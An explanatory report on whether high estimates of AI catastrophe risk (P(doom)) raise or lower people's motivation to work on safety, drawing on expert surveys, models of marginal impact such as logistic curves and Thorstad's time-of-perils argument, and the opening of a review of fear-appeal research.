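# Perceived tractability and the motivation to work on safety when risk estimates are high

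## The question, and what risk, tractability and motivation mean

Perceived tractability is how much a person thinks more work would lower a risk. It matters for catastrophic risks because people who warn of a catastrophe often give a probability for it, and some of these estimates are very high. People can take a high estimate as a sign that the problem is serious, but they may also conclude that it is beyond help. Researchers have studied this tension in health, climate change and nuclear war, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI).

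Suppose two software engineers have read the same research on the dangers of advanced AI and find it convincing. A speaker the first engineer trusts puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while a speaker the second trusts puts it at 95%. The second engineer might have more reason to leave an ordinary job and work on prevention, and still be less inclined to do it. Many people are now in the engineers' position, since figures of 10%, 20% and higher reached millions of them in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

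### The basic terms

A town on a river, with an old levee, is enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary.

A *stated risk* is the probability of catastrophe that a person or message gives, as a number or in words. For example, an engineer might warn a town that its levee has a 60% chance of failing this winter. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that "doom" can cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

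*Tractability* is how much a given amount of added work would lower the risk. If ten thousand more sandbags would cut the chance of a flood from 60% to 30%, the flood is fairly tractable. *Marginal impact* is the change in the probability of a good outcome from one more unit of work. If one more volunteer raises the chance that the town stays dry from 40% to 40.1%, that volunteer's marginal impact is a tenth of a percentage point. The two can differ, since ten thousand sandbags may do a great deal of good while one more after that does none. A person deciding whether to join an effort already under way needs to know the marginal impact of joining.

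Psychologists split the belief that action is worthwhile into parts. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out an action, as when a resident thinks she is strong enough to fill and carry sandbags. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the action would reduce the threat. The same resident may be sure she can carry sandbags but doubt that they will hold back the river. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the threat, for example that the levee will hold if everyone on the street helps. Perceived tractability is close to response efficacy, but it concerns added work on the problem in general rather than one particular action.

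*Fatalism* is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. A resident who stays in bed because he believes the flood will destroy his house whatever he does is a fatalist. Fatalism does not require a high stated risk, since most people are fatalistic about a stray asteroid that they consider very unlikely. Fatalism is not always a mistake. If the water is forecast to rise well above any wall the town could build, each sandbag is worth less than it would be in a milder flood. *Rational fatalism* refers to such cases, in which a higher risk makes each precaution worth less to the person taking it.

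### How far expert estimates differ

Real experts hold views like those of the engineers' two speakers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Those are two famous outliers. The best picture of the field comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran among researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher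 because a minority gave very high estimates. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so roughly one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more. A stated risk of 95% is therefore unusual among AI researchers, and even 20% is well above the typical estimate.

Question wording seems to account for little of this. AI Impacts asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* gives medians of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. Who answers matters much more. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before the talks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI had progressed a good deal.

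Newer expert panels have asked about different outcomes, which makes comparison awkward. Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. So some of the disagreement over P(doom) may be disagreement over how capable AI will become, and how soon. (The figures do not translate directly into P(doom). Killing a tenth of humanity is a lower bar than extinction, but permanent disempowerment might kill nobody.)

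Field's own survey asked 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, how far they agreed with nine statements, but it collected no probabilities. The answers show how poorly a single number captures what people think. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Unless quite different people skipped the two items, at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention. Agreement that the risks are overstated also varied by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), it averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry, though safety researchers were fewer than one in ten of the respondents.

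Members of the public are unlikely to see this whole distribution. They are more likely to see a single figure from a speaker or headline, or to ask a chatbot. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Someone who asks a model will probably get an answer near 10%, and may not learn how much human experts disagree.

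None of these figures measures tractability, though one recent study comes close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual, but only five if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. The bar for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction (more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses). The counts also don't show how far each risk fell, since one could drop below the threshold by going from 11% to 9%. Even so, the experts who gave many risks a substantial chance of catastrophe also thought that ordinary precautions would help with most of them, so the same person can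 consider risk both high and tractable.

The two scenarios also show that P(doom) is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean the probability of catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it than at present. Others have already factored in the prevention work they expect, and speakers rarely say which they mean. A P(doom) of 50% in the first sense suggests that more work is needed, while in the second it is closer to a prediction that much of the expected work will fail.

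### Three views that share the name "doomer"

People who worry about AI catastrophe are often called "doomers", usually by those who think the worry is foolish. The label covers at least three views, which affect motivation differently.

The mildest claim is that catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many researchers and heads of AI companies have endorsed something like this. In 2023, many of them signed a public statement, which Field quotes, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and a person with a P(doom) of 2% could sign it too.

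A much darker view is that catastrophe is probable but worth trying to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists about AI, puts the risk very high and thinks humanity will most likely fail to avert catastrophe, but still campaigns to prevent it.

Another view is that catastrophe is inevitable and trying to stop it is pointless. In arguments about climate change, "doomer" usually means someone who believes this. The view seems to be much rarer among people who warn about AI, which is unsurprising, because people who think nothing can be done have little reason to warn anyone.

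Listeners can easily take a probable catastrophe to be inevitable, and a probability estimate alone won't prevent this. Someone whose P(doom) is 95% may believe that the remaining 5% depends entirely on what people do, in which case action is the only hope. Or they may believe that the 5% is the chance that AI turns out to be harmless by luck, in which case action achieves nothing. An estimate of 20% is ambiguous in the same way, but the ambiguity does less damage because few people take "one in five" to mean that catastrophe is inevitable.

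### Four ways to measure motivation

Studies of motivation measure several different things, which this report calls *engagement*. Most use one of four measures: what people say they intend to do, which policies they support, what researchers see them do, and what job they choose. A message can raise engagement on one of these measures and lower it on another.

Intention is the easiest to express. A participant in an online experiment can tick "very likely to take action" and soon forget it. Observed behaviour, such as giving money, signing a petition or attending a protest, takes money, time or effort, and it also depends on whether there is a petition to sign. Intention can therefore rise while behaviour stays the same. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gives an informal example from university AI departments, where some researchers say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass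 people in every cognitive task soon enough, but otherwise seem to live as before. This is one observer's impression, and it concerns a belief about capability, not catastrophe, but it still illustrates how a major belief can have little effect on conduct.

Support for a policy is different again, because it asks somebody else to act. A voter who feels personally powerless can still want the government to regulate AI, and may want it all the more for feeling powerless. What such a voter needs is some confidence in collective action, not self-efficacy. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows how this can look from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow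 down alone. People who accept that reasoning can back a coordinated slowdown and turn up for work the next morning at the firm they want slowed. (The list cannot reveal how many of their colleagues had already resigned over the same worry, since only current employees could sign.)

Career choice is the most demanding of the four. It depends on savings, skills, visas, family and whether anyone is hiring, and most people face it only a few times in their lives. A frightening risk estimate could lead one person to leave an ordinary job for safety research. Another person, already doing safety research, might hear an estimate of 95%, conclude that the technical problem will not be solved in time, and quit to campaign for a ban. That second move would be a loss in a count of safety researchers but a gain in a count of political activists.

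These differences limit what any one experiment can establish. A message about a 95% risk could increase support for regulation without encouraging people to become researchers, or reduce the number who intend to change career without making them indifferent.

### Two questions and the evidence for each

How much reason a high risk estimate gives a person to work on prevention is a normative question. The answer depends on both the estimate and how steeply the chance of success rises with added effort. Useful evidence would include the record of earlier safety work, forecasts made with and without a given policy (as in the Delphi study), and models that connect effort to outcomes. It would also have to cover other problems the person could work on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' argument that attention to speculative catastrophes draws effort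 away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what a year of work would achieve on either problem. Some people also think that one has a duty to resist a catastrophe however poor the odds, and no estimate of marginal impact will change their minds.

How a high risk estimate affects the people who hear it is a psychological question that has to be answered by observing them. The cleanest design would give everybody the same evidence, randomly assign them to hear 20% or 95%, and then record both what they believe about tractability and what they do, preferably weeks later. Surveys are weaker evidence because they don't show what caused what. The audience at Harvard had very high estimates and enough interest to attend an event, but the estimates may have brought them there, their interest may have led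 them to read the pessimists, or friends may have supplied both. Even in the experiment, some listeners may not believe the 95% figure. A study that records only inaction cannot distinguish them from people who believe it and become fatalistic.

The questions arise together in cases of possible rational fatalism. Suppose the engineer who heard 95% decides to stay in the ordinary job. A psychologist could establish that the figure caused this decision by lowering the engineer's estimate of what prevention work could achieve. That would not establish whether the decision was a mistake, which depends on whether the work really would have achieved as little as the engineer thought.

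## Calculations of how much one person's work can change at different levels of risk

Whether the engineer who heard 95% was wrong to stay in an ordinary job depends on how much a year of prevention work achieves at that level of risk. A popular argument is that work achieves most when the risk is moderate, because an outcome that could easily go either way takes less effort to change than one that is nearly settled. The precise version of this argument depends on an assumption about how effort affects the chance of survival. Other assumptions are about as plausible, and under some of them work achieves more when the risk is higher.

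### The logistic success curve

If s is the probability that humanity survives, the *odds* of survival are s/(1 − s), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero when the chance is 50%, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower.

The moderate-risk argument assumes that a given amount of work adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start. If x stands for the log-odds, then

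s = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic function. Its graph is a stretched S, nearly flat when survival is close to 0% or 100% and steep in between. Differentiating it gives the slope:

ds/dx = s(1 − s)

The slope is the chance of survival times the chance of catastrophe. It is largest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero at both ends. (The psychologist John Atkinson used the same product in a formula for motivation, but that formula concerns what people feel like attempting, not what their work achieves.)

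Suppose some piece of work adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival, which multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the chance of survival starts at 50%, it rises to 52.5%. The same work raises it from 10% to 10.9%, from 1% to 1.1%, and from 90% to 90.9%. For the engineer who heard a 20% risk, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81.6%. For the one who heard 95%, it rises from 5% to 5.5%, a gain about a third as large.

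The curve's slope is at least half its maximum anywhere between 15% and 85% risk, and work achieves somewhat more at 60% than at 20%. The argument therefore gives no reason to be discouraged when an estimate rises from 20% to 60%. Work achieves much less only when the estimate is close to 0% or 100%.

People who use the curve to argue against extreme pessimism tend to forget that it is symmetrical. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a risk of 5%, where the slope is the same as at 95%. If a 95% risk leaves too little room for useful work, so does a 5% risk.

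Work on safety can still be worthwhile when the slope is low, meaning that one more unit of work reduces the risk only slightly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs the economic benefits of transformative AI against the risk of extinction. Even with a risk of around 1%, this planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. That figure is for removing the whole risk, not for one more unit of work, but it shows how valuable a small change in probability can be when the risk is extinction.

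The river town example shows why we might expect a logistic curve. The town stays dry if its levee is higher than the flood, but nobody knows exactly how high the flood will be. Another row of sandbags makes a difference only if the water would have risen above the old top of the levee but not above the new one. That is fairly likely if the forecast is close to the levee's height, and unlikely if the forecast is far above or below it. With a bell-shaped forecast, the chance of staying dry therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the levee gets higher, and the logistic is a convenient version of that curve.

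The research group Forethought uses this curve in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) and adds a number α for how far a unit of effort moves the log-odds. The gain in survival is then α·s(1 − s). Forethought notes that α varies enormously between problems, and sometimes within one problem. This weakens any comparison based on risk alone. The slope at 20% risk is about 3.4 times the slope at 95%, so the two engineers could achieve the same if the second engineer's work moved the log-odds 3.4 times as far. Differences in skill, or in how many people already work on the problem, could easily outweigh that factor.

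### Log-odds as a measure of progress

The S-curve becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. This makes log-odds a useful measure of how good a piece of work is, regardless of the state of the world at the time. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival is equally good work whether the chance of survival is 1% or 50%, although it saves far fewer lives in expectation at 1%. Contributions measured in log-odds can also be added together, while those measured in percentage points can't be combined as simply.

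Suppose the probability of survival is 1%, and a series of projects each adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival. The probability rises to 2.7% after ten projects, 7% after twenty, 17% after thirty, and 50% after forty-six. The first project adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about two and a half points, mostly because the earlier projects had already raised the probability to a level where the same change in log-odds adds more percentage points.

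Someone deciding alone when the chance of survival is 1% could judge the work nearly worthless, even though forty-six people deciding together could raise that chance to one half. But if a volunteer is confident that the other forty-five will join, the right starting point is close to 50%, not 1%. P(doom) can mean the risk with or without the prevention work that people expect, and this ambiguity can change the estimate of one person's contribution by a factor of twenty-five.

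Log-odds work less well as a goal, although Yudkowsky has proposed them as one that can sustain effort when survival looks very unlikely. Maximising average log-odds can mean rejecting a plan that raises the average chance of survival. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain 0.5% chance of survival and a plan that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The plan's average is 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But its average log-odds equal those of a 0.3% chance, so a person maximising average log-odds would reject it.

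### Work that removes a share of the risk

If work instead removes a fixed share of the risk, such as 1% of it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points when it starts at 10% and by 0.9 points when it starts at 90%. The engineer who heard 95% could then achieve nearly five times as much as the one who heard 20%. The table compares the reductions in percentage points under the two assumptions.

| Risk | Gain from adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Gain from removing 1% of the risk |
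|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.99 |

(The two columns use different units of effort, so only the pattern down each column means anything.)

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model of this proportional kind. If N people each spend x on prevention, the remaining risk is

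δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The benefit of the next dollar is proportional to δ₀. In Jones's baseline case, the initial risk is 1% over a decade, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending on prevention is then 15.8% of GDP throughout the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%.

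Jones mostly considered initial risks between 0% and 2%, which is a weak basis for conclusions about a 95% risk. The share φ may also differ between optimists and pessimists, since someone might put the risk at 95% because they think most of it is beyond anyone's control. If only a twentieth of that risk is removable, the proportional model implies that work could reduce it by at most 4.75 percentage points, which is less than the 10 points possible if the risk is 20% and half of it is removable.

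Which assumption is better depends on what the work does. Suppose the town builds a second wall behind the levee that would stop one in a hundred of the floods that get past the levee. The wall removes 1% of the risk, so a town with a weak levee gains more from it than a town with a strong one. A system for catching and shutting down AI models that have already escaped control might work similarly.

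Other work removes one danger among several. Suppose the town also faces wildfires and landslides, any of which could destroy it, and someone eliminates a separate 1% risk of a gas explosion. This raises the town's chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points if that chance was 90%, but only by about 0.1 points if it was 10%, because something else would probably have destroyed the town anyway. In this case the gain falls steadily as the total risk rises. A person who sees little point in avoiding one exposure to an infection, because they expect to catch it sooner or later, reasons in the same way.

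The slope of the logistic curve, s(1 − s), combines the two patterns by multiplying the chance that everything else holds by the chance that the extra help is needed. This makes it a reasonable default for people who don't know which kind of work they would be doing, though those who do know should use the pattern that fits.

Some disagreement about tractability is only about definitions. Effective altruists often define tractability as the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Forethought gives the example of raising the chance of success from 98% to 99%, or from 80% to 90%. Either change halves the remaining risk, so the two problems are equally tractable by this definition, although the second change gains ten times as many percentage points. Anyone who calls two risks equally tractable in this sense is assuming that the same percentage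 increase in effort would remove the same share of each.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Both models require some idea of how effort affects risk, which is hard to get for an unsolved research problem. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) instead assumes that nobody knows a problem's difficulty, D, even to the nearest factor of ten. In his model, people solve the problem completely once they have put D units of resources into it, and achieve nothing before then.

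Someone this ignorant has no reason to think that D is more likely to lie between 100 and 200 than between 1,000 and 2,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

so every doubling of effort brings the same chance of success. For example, if D lies somewhere between 100 and 102,400 researcher-years, the range contains ten doublings and each is worth 10 percentage points. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 gains ten points, and so does going from 51,200 to 102,400.

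One additional researcher-year lowers the risk of failure by 1/(z·ln(b/a)), where z is the total number of researcher-years the field plans to do, and a and b are the fewest and most the problem might need. This reduction shrinks as the field grows. If the field plans 200 researcher-years, the risk of failure is 90%, and one more year lowers it by about 0.07 percentage points. If it plans 51,200, the risk is 10%, and one more year lowers it by about 0.0003 points. Extra work helps far more in the high-risk case here, since the risk is high only because so few people are working on the problem.

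People who give the same risk estimate can differ in how much they expect extra work to help. Suppose two people both think there is a 90% chance that the planned effort will fall short. One believes the effort needed could lie anywhere within the next three doublings, so each doubling lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. The other believes it could lie anywhere within the next thirty, so each doubling lowers the risk by 3. Both report the same P(doom), but the first has ten times as much reason to recruit others. The value of extra work depends on how likely it is that slightly more effort would be enough, and P(doom) doesn't measure that.

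In the ten-doubling example, if a field has gone through five doublings without success, each of the remaining five has a 20% chance of containing the answer, assuming there is one. Cotton-Barratt allows for doubt about that assumption by multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. Someone who now puts that probability at 25% should therefore give the next doubling a 5% chance of success. A long run of failure suggests that the solution is closer if the problem is solvable, but it also makes the problem less likely to be solvable, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

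If each doubling of resources added the same chance of success, there would be a limit to how much problems could differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes a 10% chance of success per doubling as a baseline. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. A problem ten times easier would be solved by a single doubling, and problems that easy rarely stay unsolved for long. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

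There are exceptions, and they may include AI. Some problems have no solution even in theory. For others, like teleportation, nobody has a plan of attack, so there is nothing obvious for an extra researcher to do. A reader's comment on the essay compares this to Rob Bensinger's statement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Someone who agrees with that statement has a good reason to think more technical research would achieve little, but the reason is the lack of a plan, not the high P(doom) that usually accompanies it.

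Another comment describes the assumption of equal gains per doubling as a way to reason from ignorance, which people should drop once they know anything about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent any money on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not have produced one for billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made a difference.

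### Uncertainty about the risk itself

So far each person has had a single estimate of the risk, but many people are less sure. They may think AI is either fairly easy or almost impossible to make safe, without knowing which.

If a person is confident that the risk is 50%, they would expect work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding doom to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. This is the point on the logistic curve where such work has the most effect. But somebody could also report a P(doom) of 50% because they give even chances to a risk of 1% and a risk of 99%. The same work would lower the risk by 0.09 points in the low-risk case and 0.10 points in the high-risk case, so this person would expect a gain of only about 0.1 points.

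Forethought gives the general rule. Let p be the true chance of a good outcome, m its average over everything one considers possible, and Var(p) its variance. Since the average of p² is m² + Var(p), the average slope is

E[p(1 − p)] = m − m² − Var(p) = m(1 − m) − Var(p)

In the example, the average chance m is 0.5 and the variance is 0.2401. Subtracting the variance from the maximum of 0.25 leaves 0.0099. For any given average, uncertainty about the true chance can only reduce the expected gain, provided that work moves the log-odds by the same amount in every case.

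Forethought illustrates this with a campaign that has an even chance of getting a bill through a city council. If the chance is even because the councillors are undecided, a little lobbying may win the vote. But it could also be even because the mayor has already made a firm decision that the councillors will follow, and the campaigners don't know what it is. Lobbying the councillors then achieves very little.

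For betting on the outcome, a single estimate of 50% is enough, and a probability of a probability adds nothing. To estimate the effect of work, one also needs to know which possible risk levels were averaged to get the 50%, and how likely each is. This matters in practice when people can find out which case they are in. If a levee is either completely sound or completely rotten, sandbags are almost useless, but an inspection could be extremely valuable because the town would learn whether to evacuate. Similarly, a person torn between very low and very high estimates of AI risk might do more good by finding out how hard the problem is than by working directly on a solution.

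It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Forethought's main example is the chance of a "mostly-great" future if humanity survives, about which Forethought is extremely uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty reduces the expected gain from work by about 60%, which is substantial but far smaller than the twenty-five-fold reduction in the example above. Forethought guesses that the reduction is smaller for survival itself, partly because narrow escapes from nuclear war suggest that survival was never guaranteed.

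Uncertainty also affects what a pessimist should work on. Suppose someone's 95% risk estimate combines a 90% chance that the risk is 99.4% with a 10% chance that it is 55%. About four-fifths of the expected gain from their work then comes from the 55% case. That person has reason to choose work that would help if the 99.4% estimate is wrong.

### The chance that one person averts catastrophe

Whether your work on AI safety is a long shot depends on *p(you avert doom)*, the chance that your work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. People who defend such work sometimes confuse this with P(doom) and argue that the work can't be a long shot because P(doom) is high.

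The size of a risk is separate from one person's chance of changing it, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You object that this is a *Pascal's mugging*, a demand that you give something up for a vanishingly small chance of an enormous benefit. The stranger replies that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%. But that is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is close to zero.

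A researcher or campaigner is much better placed than the stranger, so the thought experiment doesn't show that AI safety work is a mugging. Most people who would consider such a career are perhaps four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. If a thousand people work on a problem, and each doubling of their number would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the next person to join has roughly a one in 7,000 chance of making the difference. These inputs are invented, and the true chance could be far lower. But people buy insurance against risks of roughly that size, and here everyone's life is at stake.

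Work can also make things worse, so the chance of causing a catastrophe has to be subtracted. If that chance were one in 10,000, the net benefit of joining would fall from one in 7,000 to about one in 23,000. In AI, safety research can give decision-makers false confidence, and some people think early warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of companies that then sped up its development. Many people in the field believe some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which.

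The level of risk changes how much such mistakes matter. Suppose a bold scheme has an even chance of adding 2 to the log-odds of survival or subtracting 2. If the chance of survival is 1%, the scheme either raises it to 7% or lowers it to 0.1%, an average of about 3.5%, so it looks worth trying. If the chance of survival is 80%, the scheme either raises it to 97% or lowers it to 35%, and the average falls to 66%. A person who wrongly believes that the risk is 99% could therefore do a great deal of damage with a gamble that seemed sensible. This danger of overestimating risk comes from highly motivated people rather than discouraged ones.

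### What survival is worth if the danger never ends

All the calculations so far treat each percentage point of survival as equally valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He is responding to people who believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically more important than causes like fighting poverty. He concludes that the first belief undermines the second.

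Let every century of human existence have value v, and let humanity face the same risk r of extinction in each century. The chance of getting through the first century is (1 − r), the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

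Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. This adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. If humanity does survive it, the value secured is this century plus the expected value of all later ones, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The benefit of the cut is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

and r has disappeared. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% gains ten percentage points of survival, each with a short expected future behind it. Halving it from 2% to 1% gains just one point, but the future behind it is ten times as long. Either achievement is worth half a century of human existence. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

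Pessimism lowers the value of a risk reduction more when the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. Reducing the risk from r to r − d adds d to the chance of survival and is worth dv/r, where v is the value of one century. A one-point cut is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the pessimist's case for prevention. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the benefit of a proportional cut in risk becomes fv/r. A 10% cut is then worth half a century at 20% risk and fifty centuries at 0.2%, so growth raises the value of prevention for pessimists but raises it more for optimists. If the work somehow reduced the risk by 10% in this century and every future one, it would still be worth only five-ninths of a century at 20% risk.

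Combining this with the logistic curve changes the moderate-risk argument. A small shift in this century's log-odds raises the chance of survival in proportion to r(1 − r), and each point of survival is worth v/r, so the benefit is proportional to (1 − r)v. Work is therefore worth most when the risk is lowest, rather than when it is moderate. If the risks recur every century, the engineer who heard 20% can do sixteen times as much good as the one who heard 95%.

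### The time-of-perils reply

Most people who warn of high risk don't expect it to recur every century. They think that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries with risk r in each, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V

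where V is the value of the safe future. The first term is always smaller than v. The second can be enormous, because it is the added chance of surviving this century and all the remaining dangerous ones, multiplied by the value of the long future that follows.

The value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how safe the world is afterwards. If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century after it, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries of human existence when the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 centuries when it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century when it lasts fifty. If the later risk is 0.01%, the figure for a two-century danger rises to 160 centuries.

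Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily risk all year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens, and should try to enjoy the time left.

Safety work can also be worth more at high levels of risk if the dangerous period is short. For work that cuts risk by a fixed proportion, the main term in its value varies with r(1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries. This term is largest when r = 1/N, so prevention is worth most at a risk of 20% per century if the danger lasts five centuries, and at 50% if it lasts two. If only this century is dangerous, a proportional cut is worth more the higher the risk, up to certainty. If the effect of work on risk follows a logistic curve instead,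 prevention is worth most at moderate risk even with a single dangerous century.

Thorstad replies that the evidence for a short time of perils is poor. Pessimists believe that new technology has made the world dangerous, so even more powerful technology should make it more dangerous still. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but they rarely explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Others hope that settling other planets will help. That would protect against asteroids, but pessimists worry mostly about engineered pandemics and hostile AI, which a few colonists on Mars might not escape.

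Thorstad has a higher opinion of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, reducing the risk towards zero. In Aschenbrenner's model, however, consumption causes the danger, while most pessimists blame technology. The argument also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between safety and consumption, but since safety benefits every country, each has an incentive to let the others pay for it.

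A more serious gap is that the paper sets AI aside in a footnote. When Riley Harris published a summary of the paper, one reader complained that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission, saying that a single paper can't settle everything and that a godlike AI that fixes everything is unproven. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues for treating AI differently from recurring threats such as asteroids, because humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If humanity survives it, a well-disposed superintelligence might be able to deal with the other dangers.

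Even a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% adds 16 centuries of expected value to a 10% cut in risk, far more than Thorstad's basic model allows. But that value depends on the later risk staying very low for thousands of years, and it would be much smaller if a dangerous century still came every so often. The two sides disagree about what happens after advanced AI arrives, and neither has much evidence.

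Later extinction risk makes little difference to the value of prevention for people who care mainly about those now alive. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, Jones calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head, without counting future generations. Even if humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, a person with forty years left would have a 91% chance of not losing them to extinction. Thorstad accepts that some prevention work may be cost-effective enough to justify for the sake of people alive today. His argument is a much stronger challenge to those who would put prevention above every other cause than to an engineer choosing between safety research and an ordinary job.

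## Theories and experiments on frightening health messages

People who hear a frightening estimate may not want to work on prevention, even if that work would achieve a great deal. Most of the experimental evidence on this comes from health psychology. Since the early 1950s, researchers have warned tens of thousands of people about tooth decay, lung cancer, HIV and drunk driving, and then checked whether their attitudes, plans or habits changed.

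Frightening health messages are *fear appeals*, which describe a threat to move people to take a recommended action. Psychologists divide the threat into *severity*, how bad the outcome would be, and *susceptibility*, how likely it is to happen to the person concerned. An AI catastrophe would be about equally severe whether someone's P(doom) is 20% or 95%, so the two estimates differ in susceptibility.

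### The drive model and protection motivation theory

In the earliest theory, the *drive model*, fear is an unpleasant state that people try to end, as they do hunger. Someone moderately afraid of tooth decay can end the fear by following the dentist's advice, but someone terrified of it may find it quicker to stop listening. Persuasion should therefore rise with fear up to some point and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

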